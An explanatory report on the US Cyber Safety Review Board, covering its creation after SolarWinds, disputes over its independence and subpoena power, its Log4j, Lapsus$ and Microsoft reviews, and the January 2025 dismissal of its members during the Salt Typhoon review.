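# The Cyber Safety Review Board: the dispute over its independence and its dismissal in January 2025

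## How the board was set up, and why it never reviewed SolarWinds

From early 2022 until January 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a panel of US federal officials and private-sector experts, investigated major cyber incidents and published the lessons. The incoming Trump administration then dissolved it to end what it called "misuse of resources", according to Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025). This halted a review of Chinese hacking in US telecommunications networks. People still dispute whether the board ever had enough legal power, and enough distance from the agencies and companies it examined, to be an independent investigator.

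### The board's design

Security specialists had asked for decades for a cyber counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. They got a version of one after the hack known as SolarWinds. In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, an American company with many federal customers. They stole intelligence from the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration, according to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. President Biden responded on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. Section 5 directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to establish the board.

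DHS launched the board in February 2022. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from federal agencies and seven from the private sector, who all had other jobs. Robert Silvers, the DHS undersecretary for policy, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a vice president for security engineering at Google, was his deputy. The federal seats went to the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other bodies involved in cyber defence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps victims of cyberattacks, held one of these seats and also administered the board. The private members served in a personal capacity under federal ethics rules, and CISA told them in its *CSRB FAQs* (2024) to bring independent expertise and not to represent an employer's interests.

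Under the order, the secretary of homeland security had to convene the board after any incident serious enough for the government to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body that coordinates the federal response to a major attack. The president could also direct a review at any time, and the secretary could start one whenever he thought it necessary. The members could not convene the board themselves. Finished reports went through the director of CISA to the secretary, who gave the president the full text and released a version without classified material.

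Nearly all critics of this design have judged it against the NTSB. Trey Herr (2024) discussed the differences at length in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, his testimony to a Senate committee. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a DFRLab brief by his colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also covers them at length.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
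| Legal basis | Executive order; the DHS secretary renewed the board every two years | Act of Congress, with a legal duty to investigate |
| Funding | No dedicated budget | Money from Congress |
| Members | Part-time, from agencies and companies | Full-time |
| Staff | None by ProPublica's account, five by Herr's | Hundreds |
| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoena power |
| Home | Inside DHS | Independent agency |
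| Replies to its advice | No duty on agencies to answer | The Transportation Department must answer within 90 days |

Biden could not copy most of the right-hand column because it depends on statute. Only Congress can appropriate money, and an agency can force a private company to hand over documents only if a law gives it that authority. The president could still tell his own departments to set something up under powers they already had, so the order rests on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the secretary form advisory committees. In an assessment of its first proceedings, written in October 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) asked for "steady and predictable appropriations", a permanent staff and certainty about its budget.

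The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, where it repeatedly had to investigate the Federal Aviation Administration, an agency of the same department. After some years, Congress moved it out. Herr expected the CSRB to face the same problem. CISA helps civilian agencies protect their networks, so reviewing a break-in at one of those agencies means judging how well CISA did, and CISA was part of DHS, which chaired the board. He did not think the board had to become independent at once, and the DFRLab brief argues that the young board benefited from DHS's resources and contacts.

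Silvers defended the arrangement. He told ProPublica that serving officials and executives brought current knowledge and could follow through on their recommendations, whereas a new agency would be "exceedingly expensive", take years to build and draw scarce specialists away from the rest of government. His argument about cost is serious, but it does not answer the complaint of Tarah Wheeler, chief executive of the security firm Red Queen Dynamics and co-author of a Harvard study on how a "cyber NTSB" should work. CyberScoop's *Cyber Safety Review Board needs stronger authorities, more independence, experts say* reports that she told the same Senate hearing that an NTSB set up this way would leave crash investigations to the head of the aviation regulator and executives from Boeing and Delta.

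The comparison with aviation makes the critics' case look a little stronger than it is. The NTSB hands a case to the police or the FBI once it looks like a crime, while almost every incident that a cyber board wants to study involves a criminal or a spy. The harm from stolen intelligence is also much harder to trace to its cause than the harm from a crash, and more of the evidence is secret.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

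The board first reviewed a dangerous flaw that researchers had found in December 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool built into software on millions of computers. The board reported in July 2022 that it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before its disclosure, and no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. It made 19 recommendations and warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years. Commentators mostly praised the report, though some thought the advice was too broad and the review came too early. The criticism of the timing has some merit, because four months after the report CISA disclosed that hackers had used Log4j to get into a federal agency.

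The second review, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, an extortion group that had tricked its way into several large companies. When the Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules against SIM swapping, in which a thief takes over a victim's phone number, its chairwoman credited the board's recommendation. But the choice of subject puzzled people, because the industry already knew Lapsus$ well and a government ransomware task force was responsible for dealing with such groups.

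Wheeler said both reports offered "very simple, consensus-based resolutions". She compared them to a crash investigation that blames the pilot for flying into the ground and advises against doing so again. Jeff Greene, a former Biden administration official who helped establish the board, was more specific. According to The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board*, he said neither review examined an incident caused by one company's failures, so neither could do much for accountability. SolarWinds would have been closer to that kind of incident.

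### The review that did not happen

The order required the board's initial review to "relate to the cyber activities" that had led the government to form a coordination group in December 2020, namely the SolarWinds hack. The board was to send its recommendations to the secretary within 90 days of being established.

DHS changed the subject of the board's first review from SolarWinds to Log4j before the members had started. It announced the Log4j review along with the board itself in February 2022. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, and Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, had assigned it. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, welcomed the launch, but his vice chair, Ritchie Torres, proposed an amendment that would have had CISA and the national cyber director examine SolarWinds in place of the board and report to Congress.

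By July 2022 reporters were pressing Silvers about why the board had not reviewed SolarWinds. Nextgov's *Cyber Safety Review Board Closes the Book on SolarWinds* (2022) describes a call in which he told them, "We have fully complied with the executive order." He said the White House and DHS had together judged Log4j the best use of the board at that moment. Adkins added that the members had found "many parallels" between the two incidents. The Log4j report offers little support for treating it as a substitute for a SolarWinds review. By ProPublica's count, it mentions SolarWinds once outside the footnotes.

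As a second reason, Silvers later told ProPublica that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that he wanted the board to work where "there is a lot of insight left to be gleaned".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was meanwhile checking how far the administration had carried out the executive order. In a draft report, GAO found that the board had not met the SolarWinds requirement and recommended that DHS direct the board to do the review. DHS objected in writing, arguing that references to the hack in the Log4j report, together with earlier research by CISA, had met the "intent" of the requirement. It called the 90-day deadline "unachievable" and said a review now would be "duplicative of prior work and an imprudent use of resources". It asked GAO to treat the recommendation as closed.

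GAO gave way in the final version, *Cybersecurity* (2024), which withdrew the recommendation, removed the finding behind it and marked the requirement as fully implemented. In GAO's table, the requirement is to "convene the board to perform an initial review", but the explanation beside it is that "the federal government performed a review". That review, by the National Security Council in 2021, is not public. GAO had not seen it either, and told ProPublica that it had interviewed "key contributors" to it.

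Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that a board report was valuable because it gave a detailed public account, which a secret document cannot do. GAO stood by its assessment, citing the work of several agencies and the guidance they had issued. That may be a fair answer to whether the government had studied SolarWinds, but not to whether the board had. Silvers later cited GAO's finding as a passing assessment of the board.

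### Avoidance, or a defensible choice?

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had repeatedly asked for the review and been "rebuffed", he wrote in a July 2023 letter quoted in *Sen. Wyden urges Cyber Safety Review Board, FTC and DOJ to investigate* (Mitchell, 2023). He told ProPublica that a SolarWinds review would have forced the members to document "serious negligence" by federal agencies, including the failure of a federal defence system to detect the intruders. He thought a board with a majority of federal officials would not do that to its own agencies.

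Wyden also said, in his office's *Wyden Statement on Cyber Safety Review Board Investigation*, that a SolarWinds review might have shored up federal security in time to stop the 2023 Chinese theft of officials' email through Microsoft, the subject of the board's third review. A DHS spokesperson replied that the two incidents were "quite different" and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the gaps that mattered in 2023. The department's reply to the charge of self-protection amounted to the reasons Silvers had already given, plus his assurance that federal members went through the same "rigorous" conflict-of-interest review as everyone else. That screening can catch a member's shareholdings, but it is less clear what it could do about a whole department's interest in not looking bad.

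The original switch from SolarWinds to Log4j looks defensible. In February 2022 the Log4j flaw was two months old and still unpatched on many systems, while SolarWinds was more than a year old. The White House, which had written the instruction to review SolarWinds, also agreed to set it aside.

The deadline is a much weaker excuse. The order set no date for creating the board, so DHS decided when the 90 days would start. Wheeler's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* gives the date of establishment as 3 February 2022. The report on Log4j, the review DHS preferred, is dated 11 July, 158 days later, so it overran the same limit by more than two months, apparently without objection.

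The argument that SolarWinds had already been "closely studied" is even weaker, for two reasons. First, the studies were incomplete. The hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and a whistleblower later told ProPublica that the company had long known about the flaw and declined to fix it. None of the government's reviews had interviewed him, and GAO's 2022 study of SolarWinds "did not engage with Microsoft." (Officials could not have known in 2022 what he would say, and a board without subpoena power might have missed him too.) Second, the urgency of Log4j had passed by the time the board chose its next subject, Lapsus$, a hacking group that the industry had already studied thoroughly. If prior study ruled out SolarWinds, it should have counted against Lapsus$ as well.

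No document or witness has emerged to prove Wyden's claim that officials skipped SolarWinds to spare themselves. Herr called that explanation speculative, and said the same of the rival explanation that a board without subpoena power could not have handled so large a case. The evidence is consistent with avoidance, but also with a department that made a reasonable first choice and then kept defending it with whatever arguments it could find.

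The board's federal majority, which Wyden blamed, may not explain why it never reviewed SolarWinds. By Silvers's own account, the White House and DHS chose Log4j and assigned it to the members. Fifteen private citizens would have received the same assignment, because the order let the secretary and the president choose the subject, and a SolarWinds review would have embarrassed their agencies.

Published criteria might have made such a choice easier to question, and Herr asked for them at the January 2024 hearing. CISA's FAQ, dated a week later, has an entry on how incidents qualify. It begins with the triggers in the executive order, the first of which is the formation of a coordination group. One had been formed for SolarWinds, but before the board existed. The DFRLab brief still described the board as deciding in private on criteria that were not public. Later that year, when an audience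 asked Silvers whether the board would review the global outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in July, he said there was "a list of criteria", MeriTalk reported, but did not explain how it applied. Herr and his colleagues wanted the board to be required to explain how the criteria applied to each decision, including decisions not to review an incident.

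## Conflicts of interest and the request for subpoena power, 2023 to 2024

DHS wanted Congress to fix some of the weaknesses in the board's design. On 24 April 2023 the board's members voted to send Congress a draft law, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. The draft, which CISA published as *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would have established the board in law and given it the power to subpoena documents and testimony.

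### What DHS asked for

The bill kept the board inside DHS. The secretary would appoint up to 20 members, and the number of federal and private members could differ by no more than one. The secretary would also pick a chair from the federal members and a deputy from the private members. Private members would serve unpaid for two years, renewable for up to two more. But the members would gain the power to open a review themselves by a two-thirds vote.

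The bill had no clause on removing board members. American courts generally treat the power to appoint as including the power to dismiss unless Congress limits it, so a secretary who disliked a review could probably have replaced the people conducting it.

The proposal would have required the secretary to assign permanent staff and allowed the secretary to borrow more from other agencies. Silvers said DHS wanted the law to authorise the board's funding, and ProPublica later described the proposal as including dedicated funding, but the text specifies no sum and creates no separate budget. The board would apparently have continued to depend on whatever DHS chose to spend on it.

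The bill's authors took more care over compulsion. The chair would start by asking for information. Anything a company then handed over, or had volunteered earlier, would count as voluntary and carry strong legal protection:

- The public could not obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- Nobody could sue the company for providing it, or use the submission as evidence in court.
- Regulators could not punish the company on the strength of that information alone.
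- The company would not lose any legal privilege by sharing it.

If the chair judged the answer deficient, the board could consider a subpoena. Two-thirds of the federal members voting would have to approve it, after considering whether waiting longer might produce the documents and whether a subpoena would interfere with a criminal or intelligence investigation. Private members could recommend a subpoena but could not take part in the deliberation or the vote. If the recipient still refused, the attorney general could go to court, and a judge could punish further refusal as contempt. Material obtained by subpoena would have none of the protections described above, although the board could choose to keep it confidential.

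A company that expected a subpoena would therefore be better off answering the first letter. Herr, who criticised much else about the board in written testimony, thought this was a clever incentive.

He also wanted the board to be able to compel "branches of government that decline to cooperate", but the DHS bill exempted federal, state and local bodies, and their employees acting officially, from subpoenas. A president can order federal agencies to cooperate, so this gap may matter less than it seems, but only when the president wants the board to get answers. The bill offered nothing new to address Wyden's worry about self-protection.

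At a security conference that April, Silvers said the board would need subpoena power only "in rare instances" and that the NTSB "almost never uses it, because it doesn't need to". He added that companies had cooperated so far, and that even representatives of the Chinese government had appeared before the board during the Log4j review.

The NTSB comparison is fair, but the companies that cooperate with the NTSB know it can compel them, so its sparing use of subpoenas is little evidence of how a board without them would fare. Silvers gave a better reason for subpoena power a year later, in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*, a podcast by Pell, Silvers and Patja (2024). He said some of the victim companies in one of the board's earlier reviews had declined to provide information. He did not name them or say what the board had missed as a result.

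### Three witnesses, three boards

The Senate Homeland Security Committee considered the board's future on 17 January 2024. It heard from Wheeler, Herr and John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose 80 members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Wheeler wanted to start again with a full-time, independent civilian agency that had its own investigators. She wrote in *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board* that industry should take part in "a helpful but constrained way". She also wanted to keep classified material out, because readers can't check a board's reasoning if its reports leave out facts. She told the senators that if part-time members had to stay, recusal for anyone who could profit from an investigation of a competitor was the "bare minimum".

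Herr was more willing to accept conflicts of interest. He told the committee that a board whose members had none would be so cut off from the systems it studied that its work would be "nearly meaningless". He proposed that half the members serve full-time and half part-time, with a full-time chair appointed by the president and able to break ties. The board would then always have enough members without an outside employer to push through an awkward case. He wanted the board to publish its recusal rules and apply them separately to each stage of a review, since a member might have a conflict in choosing a case but none in drafting recommendations. He also suggested replacing recused members with people who had similar expertise.

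The companies Miller represented disagreed about industry seats on the board. Some valued them because security firms see attacks across thousands of customers. Others feared that rivals on the board would bias its findings. According to Miller's written testimony, one company proposed that a panel of government agencies choose the incidents and a mixed group analyse them, while others suggested that only federal employees conduct reviews. ITI did want companies under review to know in advance which members would take part, and to be able to request a member's recusal.

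The three also differed on subpoenas, and press coverage blurred this. CyberScoop reported that the witnesses did not want the board to have the power until it became more transparent, particularly about how it chose members and incidents. The hearing record does not support that as a summary of all three:

| Witness | Position on subpoena power | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | No for the existing board, yes for an independent one | Industry members could use it against competitors, and officials could use it as regulation by the back door |
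| Herr | Yes, on the NTSB's model | Companies have a profit motive to withhold information about complex failures |
| Miller | Premature | New reporting rules were still unfinished, and compulsion could sour CISA's relations with industry |

Wheeler supported subpoena power on the condition that the board be independent, while Herr attached no such condition. Wheeler's written testimony urges Congress to grant the power "no matter how loudly the large tech companies lobby" against it. She complained separately about transparency. The Washington Times (2024) correctly reported that Herr and Miller disagreed at the same hearing.

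Miller based his argument about timing on a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. CISA was still writing the rules, and he thought Congress should first see what information they produced. Herr replied that such reports were like the tabs on a folder, and the board's job was to supply the contents. The two do serve different purposes. Victims file incident reports to notify the government of a break-in, often before they understand it, while the board's task was to work out afterwards why the break-in had been possible.

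ITI preferred incentives to compulsion, but it also asked for legal protection for everything the board acquired, "both voluntarily provided or otherwise". This would have weakened the incentive already in the DHS bill, because a company that waited for a subpoena would have had the same protection as one that cooperated from the start.

Miller was more persuasive about appearances. He said that a board able to subpoena competitors of its private members' employers would appear to have a conflict of interest even if those members had no vote on subpoenas. The DHS bill settled who would vote on a subpoena, but private members with no reason to recuse themselves could still have read the subpoenaed material, though they would have had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

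### The Microsoft review

Five months before the hearing, Mayorkas had assigned the board to review the 2023 theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, a case that would test many of these arguments. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers linked to the Chinese government got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

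The intruders used a stolen signing key. Microsoft uses such keys to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who holds one can forge tokens and enter accounts without a password. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the intruders use it to open government and corporate mailboxes too. State Department staff noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft, which had not detected it.

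Adkins, the board's deputy chair, recused herself from the review because her employer, Google, competes with Microsoft. Two other private-sector members also withdrew, as did two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator and had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, replaced her as deputy chair for the review.

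Silvers told Pell and colleagues in an interview that every member had to give DHS a list of all their assets, shares and sources of income, and that career ethics lawyers checked each member for conflicts at the start of a review. A DHS spokesperson told ProPublica that members had to step aside if a review included "examinations of their employers' products or those of competitors", or if they had a financial interest in the matter. The department would not say why the three officials had withdrawn.

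The agencies sent colleagues to replace their recused officials, but nobody replaced the recused private members. The report lists eight federal participants and four private ones, so a board that normally split eight to seven became two-thirds federal. The recusals removed commercial conflicts but gave more weight to the federal officials, whose own conflicts worried Wyden. Herr's substitutes would have helped preserve the usual balance.

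**Microsoft's cooperation.** The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation", which included extensive briefings and written answers, although one part of the exchange went less smoothly. Silvers said the company had answered "100 percent of our questions to the very best of our ability", evidently meaning Microsoft's ability.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post on how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft wrote that a system crash in April 2021 had produced a "crash dump", a file recording the contents of the computer's memory, and that this file had wrongly included the key. According to the post, staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account they had compromised. Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key.

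Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November but left the post as it was, telling the board that the mistakes were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, the company replied that explaining its deliberations would disclose information covered by attorney-client privilege. The board kept asking, and Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report and more than six months after the original. In the meantime, customers believed that Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the flaw.

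Nobody has established how the hackers got the signing key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer able to break its encryption, but had confirmed none of them when the board finished its review.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. For example, Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. The board made 25 recommendations, including that Microsoft consider pausing new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

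Microsoft accepted all the recommendations that concerned it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of new products, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. Silvers welcomed this, though in May 2024 Microsoft still had most of the work to do.

The review shows that a board without subpoena power can produce more than bland consensus. Wheeler's complaint about "very simple" findings was reasonable in January 2024 but much less so by April. The review also shows that a company may cooperate with an inquiry likely to embarrass it. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, since the victims included some of its most important government customers and refusing would have looked terrible.

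The Microsoft review is limited evidence that voluntary cooperation is enough. The board could judge the answers it received, but it had no independent way to find out whether Microsoft had left something out. One company's cooperation is also little indication that others will cooperate, and Silvers himself said that others had refused.

The case also does not clearly support giving the board subpoena power. The board found that Microsoft lacked the logs that might have shown how the key was stolen, so a subpoena could not have produced them. Nor would a subpoena normally have overridden attorney-client privilege. Microsoft seems to have corrected its blog post because the board kept questioning it and was about to publish.

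The case did not test the board's willingness to criticise the government. The report presents federal agencies mainly as victims or responders, and it portrays the State Department favourably. The board did find gaps in the federal rules for approving cloud services, but it did not have to explain a serious failure by one of its own members' agencies, as it would have in a review of SolarWinds.

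### Competitors on the board

In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the House Homeland Security Committee that it was "a mistake to put on the board the competitors of a company" under review, ProPublica reported, and warned that other companies might not cooperate as Microsoft had.

The recusals address much of this criticism. Of the four private-sector members who took part, one worked at a bank, one at Verizon, one at a non-profit security organisation and one, Alperovitch, at his think tank. None worked for a rival cloud provider. A critic could still object to Alperovitch's past at CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but a rule against such past ties would exclude a large share of the people who understand the subject.

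Microsoft's rivals did influence the board's findings through interviews. The board asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their own systems, and it faulted Microsoft partly for lacking controls that other providers had. A full-time agency would have had to ask those companies the same questions.

Smith's warning about future cooperation also supports the case for subpoena power, which his side opposed. If companies will help the board only when they approve of its members, the board needs some way to proceed without their approval.

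Besides citing cost and scarce talent, Silvers defended the part-time model by telling Pell that the board's bench was so "deep" that it could lose several members and still conduct a strong review. That was true of the Microsoft review, but the board lost three of its seven private experts in that case alone. Microsoft sells so many products that almost any large technology company competes with it somewhere. Part-time members' industry jobs keep them up to date, but also make them more likely to recuse themselves when the board examines a big company.

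Silvers called a new agency too expensive but gave no figure. Wheeler, who thought the NTSB's resources "tiny compared to its impact", gave no figure for the agency she proposed either. Herr's proposed board might have been a workable compromise, since only some of its members would have been full-time and it would not have needed a new agency at first.

### A bill without a sponsor

By mid-2024 nobody in Congress had introduced the DHS bill or agreed to sponsor it, although Silvers told ProPublica that the Biden administration supported it. He had said in May that Republicans and Democrats approved of the board's work and that he expected them to want to write the board into law. He said they asked whether the board might abuse the subpoena power and what it would mean for a private-sector member to issue a government order. He thought the federal-only vote and the two-thirds threshold would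 satisfy them.

Subpoenas were probably the main obstacle, but the bill also had few obvious supporters. The technology industry's trade group opposed the subpoena power. Wheeler wanted an independent agency, which the bill would not have created, and Herr supported the subpoena clause but wanted a different membership. At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked why this one deserved to be permanent. Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the committee and would have been an obvious sponsor, told CyberScoop afterwards that he was considering a bill to establish the board in law but wanted "a deeper dive" before backing any specific text.

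Because of the delay, the board still depended on an executive order. Stephanie Pell, the Lawfare editor who interviewed Silvers that May, pointed out to him that the board might not function at all if another administration stopped enforcing the order.

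## The Salt Typhoon review and the dismissal of January 2025

The board's fourth and last review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group that had broken into American telecommunications networks. The victims included Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen Technologies, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* (2025). Officials counted eight hacked US companies in early December 2024, and the count had reached nine by January.

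The intrusion may have begun as early as 2022. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, reported that the hackers exploited routers and switches to get deep into the carriers' networks, where they could see call logs and potentially monitor calls in real time. They also reached the systems carriers use for law enforcement wiretaps. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) cites reporting that this exposed a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could use such a list to work out which of its spies the United States had identified and which it had missed. The hackers also obtained call data and private communications from senior officials and from members of both 2024 presidential campaigns.

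### The review begins

In October 2024 the White House formed a coordination group for the intrusion, a step that made a board review compulsory under the executive order. Late that month DHS announced that the board would begin "at the appropriate time", according to Defense One's *China's deepening telecoms hack sparks DHS probe* (2024). On 14 November a bipartisan group of senators led by Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Silvers urging him to start immediately (Fang, 2024).

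The board first met on Salt Typhoon on 6 December. Two days earlier, Easterly had said that it had not met sooner because officials wanted to understand the scope of the breach and most of the agencies involved in the board were still responding to it. She expected recommendations in the spring or summer of 2025 and did not think the change of administration would disrupt them, according to The Record's *Cyber incident board's Salt Typhoon review to begin within days*. Mark Green, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Green Issues Statement Ahead of First CSRB Meeting on 'Salt Typhoon'* (2024) that the members had "an immense task ahead of them".

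No published account seems to name anyone who withdrew from the review. TechTarget's list of current and former members includes Chris Novak, a Verizon vice president, and if he still held his seat, CISA's recusal rules would probably have required him to step aside. The rules did less to address the interests of member agencies such as the Justice Department, whose wiretap targets the hackers had reportedly exposed. CyberScoop's *Four Senate Democrats call on DHS to reinstate Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that one conservative member suggested the board could also have examined the government's failings before the attacks.

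The board published nothing on Salt Typhoon in the 45 days, Christmas included, between its first meeting on the subject and the memo that ended its members' terms. A dismissed member told Axios that the review was in its early stages (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had left the board the previous spring, thought any new members would probably have to start from scratch. She said they would have the interview notes, but in her experience people needed to have been at the interviews to turn the notes into a report.

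### Fears of a back channel

The review also made CISA's other work harder, which included helping the hacked companies deal with the intruders. Jeff Greene was then the agency's executive assistant director for cybersecurity and a member of the board, and had earlier led the White House team that drafted the executive order. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) recalled that companies, including victims, worried that CISA would give the board whatever they told it about the incident.

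From late autumn until he left CISA on 20 January, Greene spent "considerable time" reassuring companies, in public and in private. He told them that the usual protections for shared information still applied, and that CISA would never use its response work to pass information to the board's investigators. He was astonished that they felt safer giving sensitive and sometimes embarrassing details to agencies that investigate crimes or collect intelligence than to one that only does defence. The FBI and the National Security Agency also had seats on the board, so in principle they could have passed on the same material.

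The companies had some reason to worry, because CISA helped run the board and Greene himself sat on it. Greene has since proposed that the charter state that the board gets no special access to its member agencies' response work, which suggests that the companies had no such written guarantee at the time. He does not say that any of them withheld information, and his is the only detailed account. But he had little to gain from giving that account, since he calls the failure to separate the board from CISA and other agencies "perhaps the biggest mistake we made" in designing the board.

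The arrangement made it difficult to judge CISA from inside DHS, as Herr had foreseen. It also put CISA at a disadvantage, because companies in the middle of an emergency had a reason to tell it less.

### The memo of 20 January

Chris Krebs was the first member to leave the board. He resigned on 18 January 2025, according to a spokesperson for his employer, the security company SentinelOne, who gave no reason. Krebs had run CISA until November 2020, when Trump fired him after he said that year's presidential election had been secure.

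Two days later, on the day of Trump's inauguration, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, sent a memo that ended "all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS, effective immediately". It did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board. Huffman said he was acting on the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first in its activities. Future committee work would serve only the department's mission and strategic priorities. He thanked the outgoing members and told them they were "welcome to reapply", according to the text in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025).

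An unnamed senior DHS official soon gave reporters a second explanation, saying the department would "no longer tolerate" advisory committees that "push agendas" undermining its national security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. In the remark, quoted in CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros*, the official did not name a committee or give an example of such an agenda.

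Silvers does not appear to have commented publicly at the time. TechTarget approached nine other current and former members, and nearly all declined to comment, were unavailable or did not reply.

Reports differ on whether the federal members also lost their seats. Three people told Nextgov/FCW that DHS had cleared the board of "non-government members", and *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2025) describes the dismissals the same way. Defense One's version of the Nextgov/FCW story, *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025), does not say that only non-government members were dismissed. Krebs on Security (2025), Brian Krebs's news site, reported that Trump had dismissed all 15 members, which cannot be entirely correct if Chris Krebs was one of the 15.

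Huffman's wording covers every membership, federal or private, and no public list shows how DHS applied it. The executive order still entitled the main federal agencies to seats, even if their individual representatives were removed. Silvers and Greene left government with the Biden administration. Whether any career officials kept their seats made little practical difference, because the board had lost its chair and its outside experts.

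Huffman dismissed the board's members but did not abolish the board, although many headlines said that DHS had disbanded it. The board still existed because Trump left Executive Order 14028 in force while revoking other Biden orders on technology. The same memo dismissed the members of the DHS AI Safety and Security Board, which the department listed in March 2025 among eight bodies it would terminate, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The Cyber Safety Review Board was not on that list. Broadband Communities reported that Troy Edgar, the deputy secretary, said the board would return "at the right time".

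### The arguments over the dismissal

Most critics objected above all to dismissing the board in the middle of its Salt Typhoon investigation. Thompson, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee, told a hearing on 22 January that finishing the investigation quickly was "a national security imperative". Jake Williams, who teaches at the security research firm IANS, wrote that the government should have been putting more resources into the board. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the decision "foolish" in an interview with Jessica Lyons of The Register. He faulted both parties for clearing out advisory committees whenever they take over the White House. But he thought this board was different because it conducted investigations, and he pointed out that nobody had removed NTSB members halfway through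 a crash investigation.

Montgomery described the board's work accurately, but it was legally an advisory committee, so an acting secretary could dismiss its members with a short memo.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The board had barely begun its review, so little finished work was lost. The bigger loss was the report it might have written, unless somebody else did the same job. In Communications Daily's *Trump Administration Fires Board Working on Salt Typhoon Investigation*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, predicted that federal law enforcement would pursue the case. However, a criminal investigation is mainly about who broke in, while the board would have asked why the carriers' defences failed. *Former CSRB member calls for revival of investigation into Salt Typhoon campaign* (Livesay, 2025) reported that Jamil Jaffer, a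 former board member, said in April 2025 that no government body was looking into the campaign adequately.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, said the dismissal would give the company a "free pass". That seems overstated. The board had published its harsh report on Microsoft nine months earlier, and its open review was about telephone companies. At most, the dismissal spared Microsoft a possible future review.

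In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Bellovin predicted that the new committees would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. He drew on his service on a DHS science committee under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Officials there had asked members for their political affiliation to show that the committee was balanced. Answering was voluntary, and a colleague who wrote "liberal Democrat" kept his place. Bellovin recalled that officials followed the rules scrupulously, although some undersecretaries ignored the committee's advice. His account is good evidence of how one committee worked. As of September 2025, his prediction had not been tested on the Cyber Safety Review Board, because the administration had not appointed anyone to it.

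Representative Green replied that the previous CISA director had appointed the members, and that Trump, like any new president, was assembling his own team. He said the new leaders of DHS should be free to appoint others, change the board's structure or decide that a board was the wrong way to examine intrusions. Brian Harrell, a DHS cybersecurity official in Trump's first term, called such changes common and said the work required "ideological synergies".

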